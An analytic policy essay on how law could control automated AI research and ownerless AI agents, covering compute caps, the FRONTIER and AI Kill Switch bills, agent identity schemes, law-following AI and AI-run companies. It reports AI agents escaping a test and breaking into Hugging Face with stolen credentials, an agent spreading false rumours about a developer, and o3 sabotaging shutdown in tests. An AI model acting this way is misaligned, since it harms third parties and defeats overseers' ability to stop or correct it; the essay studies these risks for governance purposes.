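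A weekly limit on agents' computing might only delay a training round. One round in the example takes about 1.1 million chip-hours. If the law allowed all of a company's agents together 500,000 chip-hours a week, they could still finish a round in the third week by saving the partly trained model at the end of each week and resuming on Monday. The law would also need to limit the total chip-hours that agents use on any one model.

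Chan and colleagues propose more oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, including ways to pause particular jobs. If a separate company owns the data centre, it could use these to stop a project even if the agents had disabled the developer's own controls. But the company would have to know which jobs were automated research, and its customers might not want it to inspect their work. Chan and colleagues also suggest running certain tests and deployments only on isolated networks, so that agents that get out of control cannot reach other systems.

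A fixed limit on computing power becomes looser as training becomes more efficient. If agents discovered how to train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power, they could train three times as many models with the same amount. The regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, and it might learn of the discovery only after the agents had used it.

### Two bills for emergencies

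Two bills would let the federal government stop a model that has become dangerous. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan sponsor the FRONTIER Act, and Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran sponsor the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A present or impending risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage | An incident that has already happened: a model interferes with a shutdown, hides from monitoring, escapes control, or unintentionally causes ten deaths or $100 million of damage |
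| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Who must obey | The frontier developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly takes part with them | A company that offers the system to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
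| Possible orders | Suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use | Any proportionate step, from suspending certain users to a full shutdown |
| Duration | Up to 45 days at first, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No fixed limit |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day for breaking an order |
| Status | Introduced in July 2026 and sent to House committees | Introduced on 23 July 2026 |

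Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the risk. The company would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. If both used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed.

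The AI Kill Switch Act would leave less time for argument. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, though the company could still go to court. Officials would consider gentler measures, such as slowing a model down or reverting to an earlier version. The bill would also require companies to maintain the technical means of stopping their models. This requirement may matter as much as the power to give orders, since an order to shut down 30,000 agents achieves little if nobody has built a way to do it.

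### Would the orders reach the right model?

The break-in at Hugging Face exposes weaknesses in both bills. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking such a test when they escaped, so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied. The government could have answered that attacking another company is not part of any test. Read literally, the bill covers only technology that a company offers to others and earns money from, so it might not apply to unreleased models that companies use to automate their own research.

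The FRONTIER Act expressly covers internal use and would let the Secretary issue an order before an incident occurs. But the known damage from the break-in was far below the bill's threshold, so the Secretary would have had to justify an order by what similar agents might do next.

The same bill deals directly with AI systems that build their successors. Unless it said otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, parameters or internal representations of data. A distilled copy would be covered even if it fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

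The outcome is less clear if the banned model only designed its successor. Suppose agents running on model A write the training code for model B and select its data, but people wrote all the data. B is not trained on A's outputs in the ordinary sense, even though A made most of the decisions. An order against A would stop its agents from continuing, but the company might still finish B with a different model's help unless the Secretary also named B in the order.

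The FRONTIER Act would also limit the government. Its emergency orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as they may have been tempted to do after June. States could not impose new transparency, outside audit or incident reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, defends a single national standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A court might still allow the emergency shutdowns that California's Government Operations Agency has proposed, because they do not clearly fall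 under transparency, audits or incident reporting.

A new Congress with a Democratic majority in the House takes office in January 2027 (Common Dreams, *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'*, 2026). If either bill has not passed by then, it lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu said his bill had to pass in 2026 (Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In September, the FRONTIER Act was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*).

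### Rules agreed before the emergency

The FRONTIER Act was introduced seven weeks after the first draft of its provisions, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as fast for Congress. Automated research could make even that too slow. At the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues consider possible after full automation, research would advance as much in seven weeks as it now does in about 16 months. In the 180 days that the bill gives officials to write their first regulations, it would advance as much as it now does in almost five years.

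Chan and colleagues therefore argue that governments should prepare measures now and activate them as evidence arrives. Stock exchanges already do this. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes. Because the rule is already in place, nobody has to debate the halt during a crash.

A rule set in advance could also slow AI research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. IFP finds the word vague and proposes a conditional version. The government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that passed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to making AI research safer, preparing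 society for new dangers, or spreading the benefits of existing models. IFP expects that AI could still improve much faster under this system than it does today.

The threshold is harder to choose than for a stock exchange, which has an exact price every second. Suppose a law required limits once a company improved its models at twice its earlier pace. METR's plausible range for Anthropic ran from 1.3 to 3 times, so Anthropic could have argued it was below the threshold and a regulator that it was above. The law would have to state in advance who gets the benefit of the doubt. It could, for example, impose reporting duties once the threshold lies within the plausible range and limit research only once the whole range lies above the threshold.

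Rules set in advance also need a way to change. Officials could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. Raising them would help if they turned out to cover harmless models. But if more efficient training made it possible to build a dangerous model with 10²⁵ operations, only Congress could bring that model within the Act.

### The case against slowing down

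Chan and colleagues expect that an acceleration could bring forward medical cures and other benefits by years or decades. Patients who die while research is delayed gain nothing from caution. IFP responds that pacing would redirect resources rather than leave them idle. Computing power taken from automated AI research could run existing models for customers or develop scientific tools. This is a good answer to the claim that pacing would stop all innovation, but it doesn't fully address the harm to patients, because a drug that only a more capable model could design would still arrive later.

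The acceleration may also never happen. In August 2026, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities, according to IFP, although Anthropic's own tests suggested one. METR's finding in November strengthens the case for a speed-up, but only at one company. Supporters of conditional rules can reply that the limits would never apply if progress stayed at its present rate. The preparations would still cost money, and the government would keep its new powers even if it never needed them.

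In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball argues that if officials tried to write safety standards for frontier AI now, they would probably make safety and security worse, because nobody yet knows what good standards would be. He prefers to have private organisations, under federal supervision, verify whether companies keep their own promises. He admits that these verifiers could grow too close to the industry, charge more than new companies can afford, or reduce verification to box-ticking.

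To address weak government capacity, IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that works with companies on testing AI. That is about 2.5% of the $3.3 billion a year that a developer must spend on average to count as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act. Even with that money, the government would depend on outsiders to notice most dangers. Under the bill, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

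A government that can stop research can also influence which company leads. Chan and colleagues warn that under badly designed rules it could slow every company except a favourite. The FRONTIER Act guards against this by requiring the Secretary to give reasons for each order, send it to Congress within three days and lift it once the danger has passed. A company can also challenge a final order in court. But except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it. If research moved at ten times today's pace, a 45-day provisional order would give a favoured rival a lead worth about 15 months of today's progress.

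Leaving companies unregulated carries a similar danger. A company that automated its research first could gain a large advantage over its competitors and over the government, and Chan and colleagues fear that existing checks on power would stop working. Heavy rules could strengthen the same companies if no one else could afford to comply. Tiers based on size reduce that problem but exempt some small developers whose models may be just as dangerous.

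Foreign competition is the hardest objection for a single country to answer. If American companies slowed down and Chinese companies did not, the Chinese models would catch up and the danger would remain. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for an agreement with China that would include a speed limit on using AI to develop AI. Amodei would also keep advanced chips from China, and LawAI argues that these aims conflict in the long run. With fewer chips, China's best hope of catching up is to use AI to find better algorithms, and a speed limit would take that hope away. The United States would have to offer equal access to chips in return for the limit.

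IFP would tighten the chip controls to lengthen the American lead and gain time. LawAI accepts controls as a bargaining tool but thinks China would refuse any deal that left it permanently behind. It points to the Cold War treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union kept roughly equal numbers of nuclear weapons. Inspectors could count missiles, but under an agreement on AI research they would have to tell whether the chips in a building were running existing models for customers or training a successor. The technology for that is still immature, so IFP wants government and industry to build a data centre where outsiders could verify what the chips were doing.

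## Can the law reach an agent with no identifiable owner?

An emergency order to shut down a model works only if somebody receives it and can obey. It would do little against catalyst agents that someone had started under a false name and abandoned. A court could still reach them indirectly, because they need computers, money and customers, and each involves a person or company that the court can name. But the court could not punish the agents themselves. Some scholars want to change that by giving AI agents legal duties, or by letting them run companies that victims could sue. Several American states are instead ruling out legal personhood for AI.

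### Hidden owners and missing ones

People have already modified openly released models made by others. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a version of a model published by OpenAI from which users had removed most of the safeguards. If an agent built on such a model injured someone, the victim might never learn whose modification mattered. But somebody would still have been running the agent. An open model mainly makes that person harder to find, because they don't need an account with the developer.

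Agents have also run outside their operators' systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026. As far as is publicly known, none of the agents in that year's break-ins later paid for its own computers and stayed out of its developer's reach.

In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Jordi Weinstock describes an agent that offered code to an open-source project and then spread false rumours about the person who rejected the code. He says the agent had no owner. Somebody presumably set it up, so he probably means that nobody could identify the owner. Better records can help identify a hidden owner, but they don't help if an agent has no owner at all.

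Weinstock thinks truly ownerless agents could arise in two ways. Agents might report to other agents through thousands of layers, until none of them has a relationship with any human. Or people might forget about agents they started, leaving them running after their task has ended. He compares these to stray dogs. The owner of a forgotten agent may still be paying for its servers, in which case the owner can be traced through the bills.

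A company might also have no people in it. In the mid-2010s, the law professor Shawn Bayern described how this could happen with an American limited liability company (LLC). Someone forms an LLC, signs an operating agreement that commits the LLC to follow a program's decisions, transfers money to it and resigns as its only member. The LLC is a legal person, so the program can in effect own property and make contracts through it. But state laws typically dissolve an LLC after 90 days without a member, and it is doubtful whether the agreement could override this. In 2018, the law professor Lynn LoPucki argued that such companies would do best in crime and other antisocial activities, and that states competing for company registrations would be unable to control them.

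Bayern's company remains hypothetical, but a company with secret owners is easy to set up. Arbel and colleagues note that a Delaware LLC's founding certificate has to give only an office address and a contact for legal papers. American companies also don't currently have to tell the US Treasury who owns them. A victim could sue either kind of company, because it has a name and an address. But collecting damages would be difficult if the company had too little money to pay and the victim could find nobody behind it.

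Courts have already dealt with software whose creators said they had given up control. In 2022, an American regulator sued Ooki DAO, an online organisation whose members ran a trading platform by voting with digital tokens. The founders had handed the platform to the organisation, hoping to put it beyond regulators' reach. The judge let the regulator deliver legal papers through a help chat box and an online forum, but also told it to deliver them to the two founders. In 2023, after nobody defended the case, he ordered the organisation to pay about $640,000.

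The US Treasury had less success with Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that the Treasury could not sanction the Tornado Cash programs that nobody could alter any longer, because the sanctions law covered property and nobody could own these programs. A legislature that wants its laws to cover ownerless agents would therefore have to say so, because laws written for people and their property may not cover them.

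### Keeping a name attached

Most proposals try to prevent the problem by linking each agent to a principal, the person or company it acts for.

| Tool | How it would identify the principal | How an agent could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | The agent presents a label that points to its owner | Present no label, or a false one |
| Signed record of delegation | Each grant of authority carries a digital signature that leads back to whoever gave the first one | Use a stolen key, or hand over work without signing |
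| Public registry | A business checks the signature against an official list of owners | Deal with businesses that do not check |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | The provider verifies who is renting its computers | Use false papers, a lax foreign provider or hacked machines |

Signed delegation is the most detailed of these. Arbel and colleagues propose a system in which the lead agent holds a secret digital key and uses it to issue limited permissions, called tokens. In the catalyst project, it might give a purchasing agent a token to spend up to $100 on reagents before the end of the month. The supplier's computer would check the token against a public registry within a fraction of a second and refuse an order for $101. If the reagents later turned up in a bomb, investigators could trace the token to the lead agent's key and then to the registered owner.

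The signature shows whose authority an agent used, which may not be its owner's. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly with other people's credentials, and even a perfect record of those credentials would have identified innocent users. Long chains of agents are also likely to have gaps in their records. If each handover between agents had a 99.9% chance of leaving a valid record, a chain of 1,000 handovers would have a complete record only 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Suppliers could protect themselves by refusing any order whose record had a gap.

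Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would use such a system voluntarily. A pedestrian cannot choose which company's AI drives the car that hits them. An agent may lie about its identity, and a money launderer would rather deal with an anonymous agent. Even an honest business may prefer not to check an agent's identity, since checking costs money and might lose it a customer. Victims may not realise that an agent was involved, a problem Interface calls invisibility.

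They would therefore eventually require agents to identify themselves in significant transactions and require businesses to check. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm, so courts could punish someone even if the agent's owner had vanished. This need not end privacy, because a shop could learn only that the agent's credential was valid, much as it learns that a bank card is valid without seeing the customer's account. A milder version would cover only finance, healthcare and other high-risk fields.

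Banks have to verify who their customers are, and cloud providers could do the same. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American providers verify their foreign customers. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Law-Following AI* that chips are a good place to apply controls because they are easy to detect and count and few companies supply them. A provider that had seen genuine identity documents could have named the person who abandoned the catalyst agents. If the documents were false, it could at least have turned off the servers. But these checks would miss anyone who ran a small open model on their own machine.

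### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Weinstock and his Harvard colleagues Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether anyone can be held responsible for them. They took the idea from medieval English law, which left most dogs alone, controlled dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated foxes and tried to exterminate wolves. The examples below come from Harvard Gazette and Harvard Magazine.

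| Class | Danger | Is anyone answerable? | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | Air Canada's chatbot | The owner corrects mistakes and compensates victims |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | Software that helps prioritise emergency patients | Closer regulation of the owner |
| Fox | Low | No | An open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed | Mostly tolerate it |
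| Wolf | High | No | An agent that can empty cryptocurrency wallets and has no clear owner | Keep it away from anything dangerous |

The three scholars want governments to keep ownerless, high-risk agents away from anything they could use to do serious harm, but not necessarily to destroy them all. Agents would carry digital "collars" that identify their owner and list their permissions and abilities. A bank's website could turn away any agent without a collar, while a shop might let it browse but not buy. Weinstock hopes that ownerless agents would then "self-domesticate", as wolves supposedly did when they found that behaving well at the edge of a village got them fed.

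An agent can change class in a moment. Weinstock says access to money makes an agent much more dangerous, so a harmless fox could become a wolf by earning or stealing some. Ownership can also be less clear than the table implies. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in had a known owner and were closer to escaped pit bulls, though Harvard Magazine presents the break-in as a version of the wolf scenario.

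The break-in also shows the limits of collars. A bank that checks collars can refuse an agent that asks for access, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without asking. Stopping an agent like that means going after the machines it runs on. In 2023, the FBI got a court's permission to take over the network behind Qakbot, malicious software that had infected more than 700,000 computers. It then sent those computers a program that removed Qakbot, and it did not need to arrest the creators first. Agents that adapted during such an operation would be much harder to remove.

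Courts can also take an agent's money without knowing who owns it. American law has long allowed cases against property itself, such as the 1828 case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*. An agent that rents its computers cannot last long without money. For example, an agent that has $6,000 and spends $200 a day on servers stops after 30 days unless it earns or steals more.

Weinstock suggests compensating victims through industry-funded insurance pools, government funds or shared liability. Britain has a similar arrangement for road accidents, in which the Motor Insurers' Bureau, funded by motor insurers, compensates people injured by uninsured or untraceable drivers. A fund like this could pay the workers injured by an ownerless catalyst business. But it would do little to prevent the next accident, because the companies paying into it would have no control over the agents that caused the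 harm.

### Could an agent have duties of its own?

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and require people to build agents that comply. A law-following AI would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. If told to find a cheaper catalyst, for example, it would not break into a rival's files to get one. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", an agent that serves its user loyally even when doing so is illegal.

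An AI agent could have legal duties without having rights. The law often gives rights to people who have fewer duties than others, such as young children and people in a coma. O'Keefe and colleagues propose the reverse for AI agents, which would become "legal actors" that could break the law but would not necessarily have any legal interests. The only precedent they find for duties without rights is slavery, which they say should not be a model for anything. They also doubt that people could withhold rights forever from agents that had become important to the economy.

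O'Keefe and colleagues respond to the common objection that AI systems are tools, and that nobody imposes duties on a knife. They argue that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Like Gervais and Nay, they would let courts rely on outside evidence for offences that depend on intention.

The Institute for Law & AI, where O'Keefe is director of research, distinguishes this "Actual Approach" from a "Fictive Approach". Under the first, an agent that fixes prices breaks competition law just as a human would. Under the second, the agent has no duties, and the only legal question is whether its act would have been illegal if a human had done it. California's SB 53 already uses the Fictive Approach in its definition of catastrophic risk.

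The Fictive Approach is easier to adopt because it does not require a new kind of legal entity. But it covers only things that humans can do. A rule that agents must carry an identifier, or must not copy themselves without permission, has no obvious human equivalent. A legislature would have to impose such duties on the agents or on the people who run them.

Neither approach would make an agent pay compensation. O'Keefe and colleagues would enforce the law mainly by penalising people who develop, possess, deploy or use agents that do not follow it. Agents would have to pass a test before anyone could deploy them in government and some other high-stakes settings. O'Keefe and colleagues are less certain what to require of private companies. They also suggest letting people cancel contracts that a lawless agent has induced them to sign, and designing chips that run only certified agents.

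These last two measures could work against an agent without an owner. Without them, the public would depend on whatever training the agent had received before its owner disappeared, and that may not be enough. At Hugging Face, an agent recognised that its attack might be unauthorised but carried on. Users can also remove the training from an open model.

### Companies for agents to run

Legal personhood would give agents rights as well as duties. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue, partly because an agent with property has something to lose. With Yonathan Arbel, they now propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that AI agents run and humans own. The company would be the legal person, and the agents would have no separate status.

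A human owner would register the A-corp and give its secret key to an AI manager, which could then issue tokens to other agents. The law would treat anything an agent did with those credentials as the A-corp's own act. The A-corp could not defend itself by showing that a subordinate agent had exceeded its instructions. Victims could sue the A-corp, take its assets and look up its owner in the registry.

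An A-corp must have a human owner, so this scheme would not give legal status to an agent without one, but it would make it harder for such an agent to buy computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect sellers to prefer dealing with an A-corp, because they could sue it if it did not pay. A model that copied itself out of its developer's systems might then have no computers to run on. The scheme would not stop an agent that could pay in advance or break into other people's computers.

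Many lawmakers reject AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine states that had introduced or passed laws denying AI systems consciousness, personhood or moral status.

| State | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Law since 2024 |
| Oklahoma | The House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 |
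| Missouri, Ohio, South Carolina, Tennessee, Washington | Bills pending |

Some of the laws denying personhood to AI are not aimed mainly at AI. Idaho also denies personhood to animals and inanimate objects, and Utah to land, plants and weather, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People* in the *California Law Review*. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, Cody Maynard, said AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. His argument against rights leaves open whether an agent could have duties.

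Idaho's and Utah's laws would probably not prevent A-corps, because the company would be the legal person. Ohio's bill would go further by barring AI systems from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability, and would hold users liable instead (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). Missouri's bill has a similar ban on corporate roles and property, according to Fox News. Either bill would make an A-corp with an AI manager illegal. Ohio's bill could also affect ordinary companies, because it defines AI broadly enough to cover software that can simulate human problem-solving (Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*).

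The Regulatory Review calls such laws premature and objects that they close the question permanently, though a later legislature could repeal them. The more immediate problem is that making the user liable does not help when nobody can find the user.

### An agent with nothing to lose

Fines and damages deter an agent only if it has a reason to avoid losing money. Arbel and colleagues argue that nearly every goal requires resources, above all computing power, so an agent that runs an A-corp has a reason to protect the company's assets. The agent does not have to be conscious or afraid for this to work, but its plans must extend beyond the penalty. An agent that is about to finish its task and shut down may have no use for money afterwards.

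The A-corp also needs enough money for the threat of losing it to deter its agents. Suppose it has $20,000, its agents could make $50,000 from a fraud, and there is a 50% chance that the authorities detect the fraud and seize everything. The fraud would leave the A-corp with $35,000 on average (0.5 × $70,000), so agents that wanted only to maximise this figure would go ahead. If it started with $60,000, the average would be $55,000, and they would refrain. In general, deterring a fraud with a gain of *G* and a probability *p* of detection requires assets above *G* × (1 − *p*)/*p*. With a 10% chance of detection, the same fraud would require more than $450,000. The agents could also move the proceeds to an accomplice before anyone noticed.

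The penalty must also fall on whichever agent made the choice. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, whom the authorities cannot tell apart, so Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change what Betty does. AI agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish, which makes such mistakes much easier. The A-corp is supposed to solve this because its managers would share control only with agents that had similar goals, and badly organised companies would go bankrupt. Those companies may eventually fail, but they could injure many people first.

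Some evidence suggests that AI systems act to avoid a loss. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that they would never run again. But these were artificial tests of 2025 models, and resisting shutdown is weak evidence that an agent would obey the law, because an agent trying hard to keep running might obey it or might hide from the people who enforce it.

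Law-following AI avoids this objection because a properly trained agent would obey the law even if nobody could punish it. But this depends entirely on the training. If the training fails, a legal duty gives the agent no further reason to comply.

### An owner with someone to hide behind

In Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), the bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, says courts must blame the human, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". This is a serious objection to A-corps, which would normally have limited liability. If an owner puts $5,000 into an A-corp and its agents cause $2 million of harm, the victims can claim the company's assets, but the owner may lose only the $5,000.

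Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can already make owners pay if they gave a company too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it for fraud. An owner who carelessly built a dangerous agent would also remain personally liable. They argue that making owners pay for harm they could not practically have prevented would deter nothing. But those owners could have chosen not to run the agent, or to run fewer copies, and liability without fault would affect that choice. Arbel and colleagues accept that lawmakers might eventually have to remove limited liability for A-corps.

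Giving agents legal duties would do less to shield owners from liability, provided that owners kept their own duties. O'Keefe and colleagues say the people who develop and direct agents should have to make sure those agents follow the law. Without an explicit rule to that effect, an owner might still argue that the agent had been told to obey the law and had disobeyed.

California's ban on blaming the AI would defeat that excuse if the excuse was that the agent caused the harm on its own. The ban might not help against the owner of an A-corp, who would rely on the company's separate legal existence rather than the agent's autonomy. A state that allowed A-corps could deal with this by refusing to register one until it had insurance for the harm its agents might do.
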